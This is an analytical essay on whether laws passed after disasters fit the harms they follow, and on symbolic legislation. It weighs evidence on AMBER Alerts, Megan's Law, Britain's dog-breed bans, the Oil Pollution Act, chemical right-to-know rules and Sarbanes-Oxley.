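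The first result limits Kingdon's theory. If a crisis draws attention away from unrelated policy fields, most advocates in those fields can't use it to pass proposals they already had. The rare large shifts in those fields seem more likely to have come from such proposals, because the crisis gave lawmakers little reason to act on those subjects. But the study measured the size of changes, not where the proposals came from, and a recession differs from a sudden disaster in many ways.

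In the later *Advancing Comparative Policy Process Research*, Nohrstedt notes that researchers usually attribute change after a crisis to people pursuing beliefs and interests they already held, and he proposes that the process is less deliberate. If so, some badly fitting laws may come from confusion rather than from a plan to exploit the disaster.

### What an early draft proves

A provision drafted before a disaster may still fit it very well, because specialists sometimes foresee an accident but fail to persuade anyone in time. DeLeo and colleagues recount that the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 passed after the Exxon Valdez spill broke a long deadlock in Congress. The act changed the rules on preventing and responding to oil spills. An old dispute about oil spills is a much better source for such a law than one about something else.

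A bill drafted before a disaster can also be better written, because critics may have had years to find its faults. People who start drafting afterwards have to work quickly and may not yet know what went wrong. The commission on TWA Flight 800, for example, made its proposals years before investigators found the cause. Drafting the new-drug clause of 1938 after the Elixir deaths did no harm, however, because their cause was already clear and the remedy was simple.

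The best way to distinguish foresight from opportunism is to look at what the drafters wrote before the disaster. Memos, hearings and earlier versions of a bill usually describe the harm the drafters had in mind. If they warned of this kind of accident and explained how the provision would prevent it, they foresaw the problem. If they were worried about prices or which agency should have more power, they probably wrote the provision for another purpose. It also helps to know whether the sponsors had already proposed the same text in response to several unrelated events, though a broad safeguard might help with all of them.

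People who want to prevent a recurrence have a reason to revise their proposal as the facts come in, as the FDA did when it added rules on experimental drugs to Kefauver's bill. Such revisions are much stronger evidence that someone learned from the disaster than the passage of a law is. DeLeo and colleagues warn that many laws passed after disasters give existing programmes more money without anyone checking whether they work.

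These methods can settle individual cases but can't show how common the problem is. To measure that, researchers would need to choose a set of disasters in advance, including some that led to no legislation, and find out when each provision that passed was first drafted. People who didn't know the dates would then judge how well each provision fitted the disaster. Their judgements would be noisy, given how often the readers in the gun study disagreed about the simpler question of whether a law loosened or tightened restrictions. But if provisions drafted before a disaster fitted it no worse than those drafted afterwards, early drafting would be a poor explanation for laws that don't fit the disasters they follow.

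## The view that some laws are passed mainly to show action

*Symbolic legislation* is law whose main effect is to show concern or action, with little effect on the harm it is supposed to address. Some legislators get most of what they want from a law on the day it passes, because voters have seen them support it, so they have little reason to find out whether it works. By contrast, the frightened legislators in Sunstein and Kuran's theory, who want to reduce a danger, and the patient advocates in Kingdon's, who want to enact an old proposal, both care what the law will do.

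The political scientist Murray Edelman developed the idea in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964) to explain a puzzle in American business regulation. The public demanded laws against monopolies and high utility prices, and Congress passed them. The companies often did about as well as before, yet few people protested. Edelman argued that a statute gives different things to different groups. Companies and trade associations want money, licences and favourable rulings, and they keep watching the regulator after the law passes. Most other people can't follow what the regulator does. The law reassures them that someone has dealt with the threat, and they stop paying attention. If he is right, a strong-sounding statute can be worse than none, because it ends the pressure that might have produced a better one.

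David Mayhew reached a similar conclusion in *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974) by assuming, as a simplification, that members of Congress care only about re-election. One way to win votes is *position-taking*, which means publicly supporting something voters like, either in a speech or by voting for a bill. A member can easily prove that he voted for a crime bill, but rarely that he personally reduced crime. The vote helps him whether or not the bill works, so he gains little by spending months on the details of enforcement.

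### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) tested whether American voters reward governments for preventing harm. It compared federal spending on natural disasters with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, county by county. The spending consisted of relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, and preparedness, such as flood control.

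Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party's vote share there rose by about 0.77 percentage points, or one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no significant effect on votes, although it did much more good. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one presidential term and about $15 in the long run. These are averages, and further projects might prevent less damage if the government has already paid for the best ones.

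Federal spending followed the same pattern as the votes, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness from 1985 to 2004. Officials at the federal disaster agency told Healy and Malhotra that critics had focused on the government's failure to help victims after a major earthquake and a hurricane.

This explains why politicians neglect prevention, but it is weaker evidence that voters reward empty gestures. Relief is real help, and voters rewarded direct payments to individuals but gave no significant credit for collective relief, such as clearing debris, even though that work is visible.

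Gasper and Reeves (2011) come closer to testing position-taking. They studied presidential and governors' elections from 1970 to 2006 and found that voters punished leaders for severe weather damage, but responded far more strongly to what the leaders did about it. When a president refused a governor's request for federal aid, the president lost votes and the governor gained them, even though the request had brought no aid.

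### AMBER Alerts

In 2008 the criminologists Timothy Griffin and Monica Miller applied the term *crime control theater* to America's AMBER Alerts, which broadcast appeals for help in finding abducted children. *Empirical evidence for AMBER alert as crime control theater* (Miller, Alvarez and Weaver, 2018) describes such policies as legal actions that are based on emotion, appear to address a crime but fail to do so, and have unintended consequences.

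Amber Alerts began in response to a shocking crime, the 1996 abduction and murder of a girl named Amber Hagerman in Arlington, Texas. The police had no quick way to ask the public for help. The alerts appear to address the crime, and *Social Psychological Influences on the Popularity of Amber Alerts* (Sicafuse and Miller, 2010) reports wide public support for them.

It is harder to tell whether AMBER alerts fail. NBC Connecticut reports that 183 alert cases in 2023 ended with the child's recovery, and that the alert was directly responsible in 49 of them. In 11 of those 49, the abductor let the child go after hearing the alert. But some of these children might have come home safely anyway. *Amber Alert Effectiveness Reexamined* (Griffin, Williams and Kadleck, 2022) examined 472 alerts issued over three years from 2012. It compared cases in which the alert helped recover the child with cases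 in which the child came back safely but the alert played no part. The two groups were similar on everything the researchers could measure, which suggests that most of the children the alerts helped recover had been in little danger.

The alerts are meant to help police find a child within three hours, but Griffin found that police issued fewer than 37 percent of them within that time, according to The Baylor Lariat. Officers first have to check that a case meets the criteria for an alert, and in the most dangerous cases the delay may be fatal.

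*Fear, Hype, and Stereotypes: Dangers of Overselling the Amber Alert Program* warns that the program may lead parents to wrongly assume the government has child abduction under control. Publicity about abductions by strangers also distracts people from abductions by relatives, which are the vast majority of cases.

"Theater" is too harsh a word for the alerts themselves. They address a real gap that the Hagerman case exposed, and Miller and colleagues concluded that they meet only some of the criteria for theater. The comparison of cases can't rule out that a few children were in serious danger that police records didn't show, and a broadcast costs little. The criticism applies better to officials who say the alerts have saved hundreds of lives.

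### Megan's Law

In July 1994 a neighbour murdered seven-year-old Megan Kanka in New Jersey. Her parents hadn't known that he had earlier convictions for sexual offences. Within about three months New Jersey passed Megan's Law, which required the authorities to tell residents about convicted sex offenders living nearby. Congress extended the requirement to every state in 1996.

This policy, called *notification*, differs from *registration*, which requires convicted people to give their details to the police but doesn't make those details public. In a 1994 law named after another child, Jacob Wetterling, Congress had already told the states to create registers.

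Prescott and Rockoff (2011), in *Do Sex Offender Registration and Notification Laws Affect Criminal Behavior?*, separated the effects of registration from those of notification. They used monthly crime reports from 15 states, which had started the policies at different times and had registers of different sizes. If a notification law takes effect while the register is empty, any fall in crime must come from deterring people who aren't on it. An effect on people who already have convictions should grow as the register does.

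Registration seemed to reduce reported sex offences. The average area had about nine a year per 10,000 people, and a register of average size, about 16 names per 10,000, reduced that number by 1.21. The fall was clearest in offences against neighbours and acquaintances, which makes sense if the police were watching registered people near their homes. Offences by strangers did not fall.

Notification reduced offences by 1.17 per 10,000 people when the register was empty, but the reduction shrank by 0.082 for each name per 10,000 people on the register. The reduction was about 0.8 at 4.7 names per 10,000 and disappeared at about 14, which is fewer than the average register held. Prescott and Rockoff suggest that the threat of public exposure deters some people from a first offence, while actual exposure may make those already convicted more likely to reoffend because they have less to lose.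 The estimated deterrent effect is less certain than the effect of registration, because it fell by more than half when they allowed for a separate trend in each state.

Zgoba and Mitchell (2021), in *The effectiveness of Sex Offender Registration and Notification*, combined 18 studies covering 474,640 people released after sexual offences. The odds of reoffending were 3.8 percent lower under registration and notification laws, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Agan and Prescott (2021), in *Offenders and SORN Laws*, also found virtually no evidence that these laws reduce reoffending, although Prescott co-wrote the more favourable study.

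Of the studies behind the combined figure, seven found that the laws reduced reoffending and five found that they increased it. One of those five, a doctoral dissertation on Maryland, put the odds 25 times higher. A simple geometric average of the other 17 results gives odds about 20 percent lower, but that reduction is not statistically significant by the usual standard. Zgoba and Mitchell also did not exclude studies with weak methods. Their result is good evidence against a large, reliable benefit, but it doesn't rule out a modest one. It also doesn't cover any effect on first offences, because everyone in the data already had a conviction.

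Megan's Law fits the case that prompted it quite well, since a warning might have led Megan's parents to keep her away from the neighbour, but it fits the wider risk poorly. Zgoba and Mitchell cite a study of New York in which first-time offenders accounted for more than 95 percent of arrests for sexual offences. Even if notification had stopped every repeat offence, it would have prevented fewer than one in 20 of the offences that led to those arrests.

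### Dangerous dogs

Britain passed the Dangerous Dogs Act in 1991 after a series of attacks, including one by a pit bull terrier on a six-year-old girl in Bradford. The Act is best known for banning types of dog. *The Use of Structured Professional Judgement* lists the pit bull terrier, the Japanese Tosa, the Dogo Argentino and the Fila Brasileiro. The government added the American XL Bully from February 2024. It is a crime to own a banned dog without a certificate of exemption. The Act also makes it a crime to let a dog of any breed get dangerously out of control.

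A rise in deaths from dog attacks prompted the XL Bully ban. A safety charity counted six deaths in 2022 and 20 in 2023, according to Newswav's *Fatal dog bites soar by more than 200 per cent*, but *Burden of Paediatric Dog Bite Injuries on the Emergency Department* puts the 2022 figure for England and Wales at ten. The government said that XL Bullies had been "disproportionately involved" in deaths since 2021, according to the BBC's *What is the XL bully ban and how dangerous are the dogs?*. If so, the ban was a fitting response to the deaths, although it would have done nothing about attacks by other dogs.

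Banning types of dog has not controlled dog-related injuries overall. BMJ Group reports that hospital admissions for these injuries in England rose from 4.76 per 100,000 people in 1998 to 18.7 in 2023, while the original four types were illegal. Admissions might have risen faster without the ban, since people may have bought more dogs of other kinds. But the list of banned types can't explain much of the trend. Webb's *Call to action following increase in dog attacks* reports that admissions rose by almost 55 percent in Wales and 14.7 percent in England over one eight-year period, although the Act applies in both.

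It is too early to judge the XL Bully ban from hospital figures. The most recent, from a minister's answer of July 2025 reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Dangerous Dogs* (2025), show 10,678 admissions in England in the year to March 2024. The ban had been in force for only two months by then.

Police figures show no overall fall in dog attacks. Countryfile's *Two years on* reports 32,568 recorded offences in 2024, compared with 31,398 in 2023. Elliott counts only attacks that caused injury, and reports 29,400 in 2025, up from 16,040 in 2020. Police chiefs had warned that the ban would be no "overnight fix", according to The Independent's *Number of dog attacks rose after XL Bully ban*. Their warning was reasonable, because people who obtained exemptions could keep their dogs.

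These totals can't show whether the ban is saving lives. Dogs kill perhaps 10 or 20 people a year in Britain and injure many thousands, so deaths from XL Bullies could fall sharply while total attacks kept rising. Checking would require data on which types of dog were responsible, which the official figures don't record.

Critics would prefer rules about owners. Lisa Sparkes, a criminologist at Bangor University, thinks the law should concentrate on irresponsible ownership, training and socialisation (Mansfield, 2026, *Targeting XL Bully won't solve dog aggression, new study warns*). Researchers cited by BMJ Group found that most of the injury claims they studied involved unrestrained dogs away from people's homes, and suggested making leads compulsory on roads and in public spaces. This rule would apply to every breed, so it fits the wider risk better than a ban on one breed.

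### In defence of symbolic laws

One defence is that a law can change behaviour by expressing a norm. Sunstein, who thinks that fear often produces bad laws, has also written in favour of this expressive function. For example, the police hardly ever enforce laws that require people to clean up after their dogs, but owners learn from them what their neighbours expect, and the neighbours feel more confident complaining. If behaviour changes as a result, the law has reduced the harm it was meant to address and isn't merely symbolic. Expressing a norm could also partly explain Prescott and Rockoff's evidence on first offences, though they attribute it to fear of punishment. This defence requires evidence that behaviour changed, since almost any useless law expresses disapproval of something.

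Reassurance also has value in itself. Fear makes people miserable and can make them keep their children indoors. Telling them that the odds are tiny may not help, because of probability neglect. A cheap measure that calms them could then be worthwhile even if it prevents no crimes. This works best when the danger is small. If it is large, reassurance is harmful because, as Edelman argued, people stop demanding a remedy they still need. A parent who relies on AMBER Alerts for protection against the remote danger from strangers loses little, but one who relies on a public register may overlook the danger from a relative or family friend with no convictions.

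A weak statute can also be a first step. Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 originally applied its rule on out-of-control dogs mainly to public places, and Parliament extended it to private homes in 2014. Amending the act was probably easier than passing a new law, but it took 23 years. Congress took 32 years to replace America's weak food and drug law of 1906, and did so after another disaster.

Legislators may also expand the part of a law that doesn't work. In 2006 Congress passed the Adam Walsh Act, which set tougher national standards for sex offender registration and notification. Freeman (2025), in *The dangers of federalizing crime law*, found that the act lengthened registers in the states that complied but did not reduce sex crimes. Zgoba and Mitchell argue that long registration can also do harm by making it hard to find work or housing, though Flattery and Noel (2020), in *Sex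 Offender Registration and Notification Policies*, consider the evidence of harm to registered people inconclusive.

### Telling a symbolic law from a sincere failure

Poor results don't prove that a law was symbolic, because its sponsors may have expected it to work. A legislator can also believe in a bill and enjoy the publicity it brings. Sponsors' actions are better evidence of their motives than their statements are.

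When a law passes, observers can check whether it gives anyone the money, staff and legal power to enforce it. They could do this with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 American law on intimate images published without consent. They can also check whether legislators ignored evidence that the plan would fail, or rejected an equally popular alternative that would have worked better. A law with no budget and no penalties is probably symbolic. A law that has both may also be symbolic, since governments sometimes spend heavily on gestures. Countryfile reports that the cost of dangerous dogs to the police may have reached £25 million, up from £4 million in 2018.

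After a law is passed, the most useful evidence is whether the government tries to find out if it is working. Britain has banned dogs by type since 1991, but its official figures on attacks still don't record the type of dog. A minister who wanted to know whether the bans saved lives would have started collecting that information.

How legislators respond to bad results can also show whether they meant a law to work. They seem to have been sincere in passing the American sex-offender registration laws of the 1990s, which gave the police information they could use, and it was plausible that warning families would protect children. By 2006 the first studies, in Washington state and Iowa, had found no significant fall in reoffending. The studies were small, so Congress could reasonably have doubted them and ordered better ones before going further. A sincere reason for keeping people on registers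 for life is harder to find now, when Zgoba and Mitchell report that even high-risk offenders pose little further risk after 10 to 15 years without an offence.

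## The view that disasters let needed reforms pass

Defenders of post-disaster laws often accept that these laws are flawed, but they think critics are wrong to compare them with the laws experts would have written with plenty of time. If those laws could never have passed, the alternative was no law, and a hurried, imperfect law may be much better than none. The law professor John Coffee defends financial reforms on similar grounds.

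The argument depends on preventive laws being hard to pass in normal times. Their costs often fall on a few companies that know what they stand to lose and can pay lobbyists, while the people who benefit will never find out that they would have been hurt. Romano (2024), in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, criticises crisis laws but agrees that American institutions make legislation slow, because opponents can stop a bill at many points. The bill behind the 1938 drug law had been stuck for more than four years when Elixir Sulfanilamide began killing people.

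Suppose a careful bill would prevent 80 percent of some kind of accident but has only a one-in-ten chance of passing. A cruder bill would prevent 30 percent, and a disaster has made it certain to pass. On average the careful bill prevents 8 percent of accidents, so the crude one is the better choice. This could change if passing the crude bill ruined the chances of a better one later. Romano thinks financial laws tend to stay in place, partly because legislators move on to other subjects and partly because companies that have paid to comply have less reason to lobby for changes.

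### The Oil Pollution Act

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled more than 11 million gallons of crude oil. In *Crisis, Policy Learning, and the Emergence of a Regime for Oil Spill*, Eisner (2014) describes the law at the time as a patchwork of four federal statutes with four separate funds. One of the main clean-up funds held $4 million, while Exxon was spending $1 million a day.

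Reform had stalled because industry and coastal states were blocking each other. Oil companies, shippers and insurers wanted a single national limit on liability. Most states set no limit at all, and the coastal ones used the Senate to stop any bill that would override their stricter laws.

The Exxon Valdez spill and three more spills within a single 24-hour period ended the deadlock. Moorman and Stone's *Introducing the Oil Pollution Act of 1990* reports that both houses of Congress passed the Act unanimously. Shipowners had already been liable for spills without proof of negligence, but only up to $150 per ton of the ship's size. The Act raised the limit to $1,200 per ton and removed it for owners who were grossly negligent or broke the Act's safety standards. It also taxed oil to build a $1 billion clean-up fund, made companies plan for worst-case spills, and required double hulls on new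 tankers. Helton's *A Final Farewell to Single-Hull Oil Tankers* (2014) explains that single-hulled tankers had to leave American waters by January 2015.

A second hull may keep the oil in if a tanker hits a reef and the rocks tear only the outer hull, but it doesn't prevent the collision. Human error causes most tanker accidents, so some critics thought the money spent on second hulls would do more good elsewhere. Liability gives owners a reason to prevent any kind of spill, including one caused by a tired crew.

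Eisner reports that spills averaged 11.86 million gallons a year from 1973 to 1990 and 1.9 million from 1991 to 2009, a fall of 84 percent. The Exxon Valdez spill accounts for only about 5 percent of the oil spilled in the earlier period, so it can't explain the drop. Hurricanes Katrina and Rita caused more than a quarter of the oil spilled in the later period.

Spills had been falling before 1990, however, and some of the later decline might have happened without the Act. To estimate the Act's own effect, Homan and Steiner (2008), in *OPA 90's impact at reducing oil spills*, modelled the number of spills each year from 1976 to 2004, allowing for the amount of oil shipped, the number and size of tankers and the price of oil. They estimated that liability and the other measures unrelated to hulls reduced spills of over 10,000 gallons by about 63 percent. Their model predicted 26 such spills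 in 2004 without the Act, compared with the five that occurred.

That estimate is probably too precise. The prediction for 2004 rests on only 15 years of data from before the Act, and the model has no separate term for the decline already under way. The estimate also includes the effects of anything else that changed around 1991. Other oil companies had just watched Exxon pay for an enormous clean-up, and may have become more careful even without the Act.

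The evidence on double hulls is mixed. Homan and Steiner found that the hulls reduced large spills in yearly data but not quarterly data. The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) reports no spill of over a million gallons from 1991 to 1995, the longest such period since records began in 1973, although it notes that one or two accidents could have changed that result. Existing single-hulled tankers had only begun to leave service by then, which suggests that double hulls can't explain the early improvement.

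Double hulls may have done more to reduce spills in later years. According to Insurance Journal's *Oil Spills Dropped Dramatically Last Decade* (2022), tanker spills fell 96 percent, from 1.6 million gallons a year in the 1990s to 61,600 in the most recent decade covered. Pipeline spills fell 80 percent over the same period, so better hulls can't be the whole explanation.

The Act therefore fits both the event and the risk of tanker spills well. It looks less successful if the underlying risk is that oil companies are unprepared for any kind of large accident. In 2010 a blowout at the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico released far more oil than the Exxon Valdez had. Plater (2010), in *Learning From Disasters*, asked whether the response would finally address the "systemic flaws" that the Alaskan spill had revealed 21 years earlier.

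### The right to know about chemicals

In December 1984 gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killing more than 2,500 people and injuring over 200,000. Nine months later the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, released a different toxic chemical, and more than 150 people needed medical attention. Wolf (1996), in *Fear and Loathing about the Public Right to Know*, recounts that company officials in West Virginia did not alert local authorities because they thought the gas would stay inside the plant's perimeter. In both places the authorities were unsure what the substance was or how to protect people. The EPA counted more than 6,900 such releases in the United States over five years, with 135 deaths.

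Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in 1986. Its emergency rules require companies to tell the authorities if they store large amounts of especially dangerous chemicals, and to report significant leaks immediately. Local committees must write plans for accidents. These rules fit the West Virginia leak closely, but they were designed more to limit the harm from leaks than to prevent them. Montgomery (1986), in *Reducing the Risk of Chemical Accidents*, argued that an effective programme needed to do both. Coming Clean's *EPA Must Strengthen Protections for Citizens* (2021) dates the federal requirement for accident-prevention plans to 1990.

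The planning has been uneven, partly because Congress provided no money for it. Anderson and Lawler studied eight Oklahoma communities and found that regulated companies chaired and supported the most active committees, which communicated mostly with industry rather than the public. When journalists around the country asked to see local emergency plans, which the Act makes public, officials granted 44 percent of the requests in full and refused 36 percent outright (Kim 2007, *Journalist Audit Underscores Lack of Transparency*).

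The Act's best-known provision, section 313, addressed a much broader problem than the Bhopal leak. It makes large manufacturers report how much of each listed chemical they release into the air, water and soil each year during normal operations. A factory with a tank of deadly gas could have truthfully reported that it had released none. The EPA publishes the reports in a database called the Toxics Release Inventory. The original list contained 320 chemicals, and EPA (2015) records that more than 19,000 factories sent in over 74,000 reports in the first year. The inventory didn't cover accidents at first, and Congress added one-time releases only in 1990.

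Before Bhopal, workers and local campaigners had demanded this kind of information and won right-to-know laws in some states and towns. Industry and President Reagan's EPA fought the federal version, which Congress attached to a bill revising Superfund. Wolf believes that section 313 became one of the most important American environmental measures in decades because publicity put pressure on polluters. Companies had warned that they would lose trade secrets, but only 28 of the 19,000 factories claimed any in their first reports. A more serious weakness is that factories report estimates, so a company can appear to pollute less by changing how it calculates its emissions.

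Section 313 is useful, but it had little to do with the disaster that prompted it. It addresses harm from everyday pollution, while the people of Bhopal died in a sudden accident. Its success shows that a mismatched law can still be worth having, but not that critics are wrong about the mismatch. Even without Section 313, there would have been some disclosure laws, since some states already had them and others might have followed.

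### What governments learn

Some defenders make the stronger claim that disasters teach governments what to fix. The political scientist Thomas Birkland has studied this for decades and finds that it doesn't happen very often. Birkland, in *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?*, sorts official responses into five patterns:

| Response to the disaster | Example |
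|---|---|
| Abrupt change, with little attempt to learn | The USA PATRIOT Act after September 11 |
| A superficial investigation that states the obvious or protects officials | The White House report on Hurricane Katrina |
| An investigation, but changes that have little to do with its recommendations | The Department of Homeland Security, launched two days before the September 11 commission was set up |
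| A careful investigation, but no change | Some aviation accidents |
| A careful investigation that leads to well-designed changes | Closer inspection of heat shields after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia |

Only the Columbia response counts as full learning. Birkland calls the reports produced in the first three patterns *fantasy learning documents*, because their main purpose is to prove that someone has "done something". He adapted the phrase from one that the sociologist Lee Clarke used in *Mission Improbable* for plans made before disasters, including unrealistic plans for cleaning up oil in Prince William Sound before the Exxon Valdez ran aground. The criticism is a warning about the Oil Pollution Act and the right-to-know law, because both addressed bad planning by requiring more plans.

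Birkland's findings are weaker evidence against the more modest claim that disasters help good proposals pass. *Lessons of Disaster* lists existing policy ideas among the conditions for change after a catastrophe, along with media attention and active advocacy groups. Campaigners had been telling legislators before Bhopal that neighbours should know what a factory emits, so legislators didn't have to learn this from the disaster.

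*Policy Shock* (2017), a collection of essays and ten case studies on offshore oil, nuclear power and finance, finds a similarly wide range of responses. Some governments cover up their inaction with cosmetic changes. Others create stronger incentives, demand more transparency, reorganise agencies or tighten standards. *Policy Shock* suggests that governments set up permanent expert bodies to investigate crises and recommend policies. Such a body could start work on the first day of a crisis, which might help it reach a conclusion before the public loses interest.

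If disasters overcome the usual obstacles to reform, policymaking in a crisis should look different from policymaking at other times. Baumgartner and Chaqués Bonafont (2025) write in *Policymaking in times of crisis* that it may not be so different, and that crises often produce limited or merely symbolic change. Their paper introduces 14 studies in a special issue of the *Journal of European Public Policy*.

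The evidence from individual studies is mixed. Shafi and Mallinson compared 80 countries' responses to COVID-19. Countries where many parties or levels of government shared power made policy in much the same bursts as the rest, which suggests that urgency overcame the usual obstacles. But federal countries had significantly higher death rates, perhaps because they had more trouble carrying out their decisions. A study of three national crises in Israel found that prime ministers rarely changed the cabinet's agenda at the last minute, because they depended on agreements with their coalition partners.

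### Why famous successes can mislead

People remember the Oil Pollution Act and the Toxics Release Inventory partly because they seem to have worked. Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in *Recalibrating risk*, the concluding chapter of *Policy Shock*, that they studied cases in which some regulatory change typically followed a crisis. They name Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as crises that perhaps produced no significant change. They also note that Congress created a programme against acid rain in 1990 without a preceding crisis, so preventive laws can pass in normal times.

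Judgements made just after a disaster are unreliable too. Coglianese and Carrigan (2012) argue in *Oversight in Hindsight* that critics and lawmakers typically turn first to regulation after a national disaster, according to a summary in the Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Breakdown in the United States*. But a disaster doesn't prove that the rules were too weak. If 200 chemical plants operate under a strict rule that cuts each plant's chance of a serious accident to one in 2,000 a year, there is still a 63 percent chance of at least one accident over ten years. People would see that accident but not the ones the rule had prevented.

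The rules may also be adequate and the fault may lie elsewhere. In a separate essay, Coglianese notes that legislators can't realistically cut agencies' budgets and expect them to find every danger in hundreds of thousands of businesses. If inspectors missed a hazard because there were too few of them, a stricter rule wouldn't fix the shortage. Sometimes, though, the obvious complaint is correct. *Economic analysis, risk regulation, and the dynamics of policy regret* (Bennear, 2017) cites the congressional finding after Katrina that engineers had designed New Orleans's levees for "standard" hurricanes, not the most severe ones.

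Bad luck can also make a reform look better than it is. If a disaster was partly due to chance, the following years would probably be safer even without a new law.

To test whether disasters help good laws pass, researchers would need to start with proposed bills. They could take every serious bill on a type of accident from a given period and sort the bills by whether they passed after a disaster, passed without one or never passed. They would then compare the harm that followed in each group, allowing for existing trends. Including the failed bills matters most, because the defence of crisis laws depends on what would have happened if those laws had not passed.

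Romano's study of banking is a partial model. She narrowed a government agency's list of important American banking laws to 25. Congress passed ten of them during a financial crisis or within two years of its end, and the other 15 in normal times. Her crisis periods cover 21 of the 84 years from 1927 to 2010, so Congress passed an important banking law about every two years in those periods and every four years otherwise. A crisis clearly helps such laws pass, but when Congress has not passed one in a crisis, it has often passed one later.

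Romano also found that the crisis laws contained more regulation and were more complex. She didn't measure whether these laws prevented bank failures, and her list leaves out bills that never passed.

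## Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank: were they worse for being passed in a crisis?

Romano based her criticism of crisis laws largely on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. She thinks both were mostly misguided and blames the crisis conditions in which Congress wrote them. Her opponents reply that the haste did little harm, or that Congress would have passed nothing if it had waited. The provisions of each statute have quite different histories, so it helps to consider them separately.

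### How Sarbanes-Oxley passed

Enron, a Houston energy company, hid debts in partnerships kept off its balance sheet. It went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000, Andersen had earned slightly more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it.

Romano (2005), in *Quack Corporate Governance*, describes what Congress did next. The House passed a bill in April 2002 after one day of debate. Senator Paul Sarbanes spent months on a different bill, which seemed stalled by June. Then news broke that the telephone company WorldCom, another of Andersen's clients, had recorded billions of dollars of running costs as investments, which made its losses look like profits. By late July the stock market had lost more than a third of its value in a year. The Senate brought its vote forward, and President Bush signed the Act on July 30. Senator Phil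 Gramm, who had opposed the bill, said it was "hard to argue logic in a feeding frenzy".

Romano's longer article, *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), argues that reformers used this policy window to pass ideas they had promoted for years, which had little or nothing to do with Enron's collapse. Her most extreme example is a separate campaign finance law that had been stuck in Congress before the scandal. Enron had given money to politicians, but nobody claimed that these donations caused its bankruptcy.

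She also argues that four of the reforms would not work, and that Congress ignored research showing this. These four rules govern how companies run themselves, a subject Congress had traditionally left to the states.

### The four rules Romano attacked

The first rule requires every member of the audit committee, the group of directors that deals with a company's auditor, to be independent, with no other financial tie to the company. This would have changed little at Enron, where the committee already consisted of outside directors and had a former accounting professor as its chair. Stock exchanges had also adopted rules on independent audit committees in 1999.

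The second rule bans auditors from selling their clients many other services, such as designing financial software or valuing assets. Romano counted the studies on both rules:

| Question | Studies | Against the rule | Inconsistent | In favour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Do fully independent committees improve company performance? | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Do they reduce false or faulty accounts? | 12 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
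| Do other services make audits worse? | 25 | 19 | 1 | 5 |

Romano combines the first two rows and reports that ten of 16 studies found no benefit from full independence. But Congress wanted honest accounts, not higher profits, and the studies were almost evenly divided on whether independence made accounts more honest. She suggests that the favourable results could be false positives, but at the usual standard of significance, chance would produce fewer than one false positive on average in 12 studies. Her better explanation is that well-run companies may choose independent directors, in which case the directors aren't the reason for the honest accounts.

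The evidence on other services is more one-sided. Three of the 19 studies even found that these services improved audits, perhaps because the auditor learned more about the company. But most of this research tests for an effect across large numbers of ordinary companies. If consulting fees corrupted only one audit in several hundred, such a study could easily miss it, even though that audit might involve a failure as large as Enron.

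The ban was also relevant to the Enron scandal, although it had been proposed earlier. Arthur Levitt, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock market, had tried to impose it in 2000 because he thought consulting fees gave auditors a reason to indulge their clients. Congress had sided with the accountants. Andersen's work for Enron was the kind of arrangement that worried Levitt, though he may have been wrong about how much the fees mattered.

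The third rule bans most company loans to directors and senior executives. Unlike the first two, nobody had been campaigning for it. The House and Senate bills had only required companies to disclose such loans. Senators Charles Schumer and Dianne Feinstein added the ban on the Senate floor, without debate, after reports that executives at Enron, WorldCom and two other companies had borrowed very large sums from their employers.

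The companies' loans to executives were infuriating, but the companies didn't use them to falsify their accounts. The loans were most closely linked to the fraud at WorldCom, whose chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, had borrowed about $400 million from the company, largely to pay off debts secured on his WorldCom shares. Those debts gave him a strong reason to keep the share price up. A ban on company loans would probably have made him sell shares sooner, but he could still have borrowed from banks.

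Romano calls the ban on loans to executives a self-evident error because executives who received loans to buy shares ended up owning more of the company, which should align their interests with those of other shareholders. This rests on one study, in which the increase was small compared with the loans. Her criticism of how the rule passed is stronger. The ban, which was a new idea rather than a recycled one, is the best evidence in either statute that haste made the law worse.

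Under the fourth rule, chief executives and chief financial officers must certify that their company's reports contain no material misstatements and that they have checked its internal controls. Even before the law, they had to sign the annual report, and knowingly filing a false one was illegal. The certificate mainly makes it harder for them to plead ignorance, as Ebbers did at his trial in 2005. Two studies tested whether certification gave investors new information. One found no effect, while the other found that early certification was good news about bank holding companies, whose finances are hard for outsiders to judge. Romano would have made certification voluntary, but executives with something to hide could then refuse, and investors would not know why they had refused.

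### The audit board and section 404

Romano's article doesn't evaluate the new board that oversees auditors. Coates and Srinivasan's *SOX after Ten Years* (2014) treats this board as one of the Act's two core parts, along with the audit of companies' internal controls under section 404. So even if Romano is right about all four rules, she has not shown that the Act as a whole was a mistake.

Before 2002, auditors of public companies answered to state licensing bodies and to a part-time oversight board that the audit firms dominated. Sarbanes-Oxley replaced this arrangement with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards, inspects audits and disciplines firms. Only two of its five directors can be auditors. It charges fees to audit firms and public companies, so it doesn't depend on Congress for its yearly budget.

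The board fits the event well, because Andersen had audited both Enron and WorldCom and no strong regulator was checking its work. It also fits the risk, because it covers every firm that audits a company listed on the American stock market. Nobody can prove that inspectors would have stopped Andersen from approving Enron's accounts, but they would have had a chance to examine its work.

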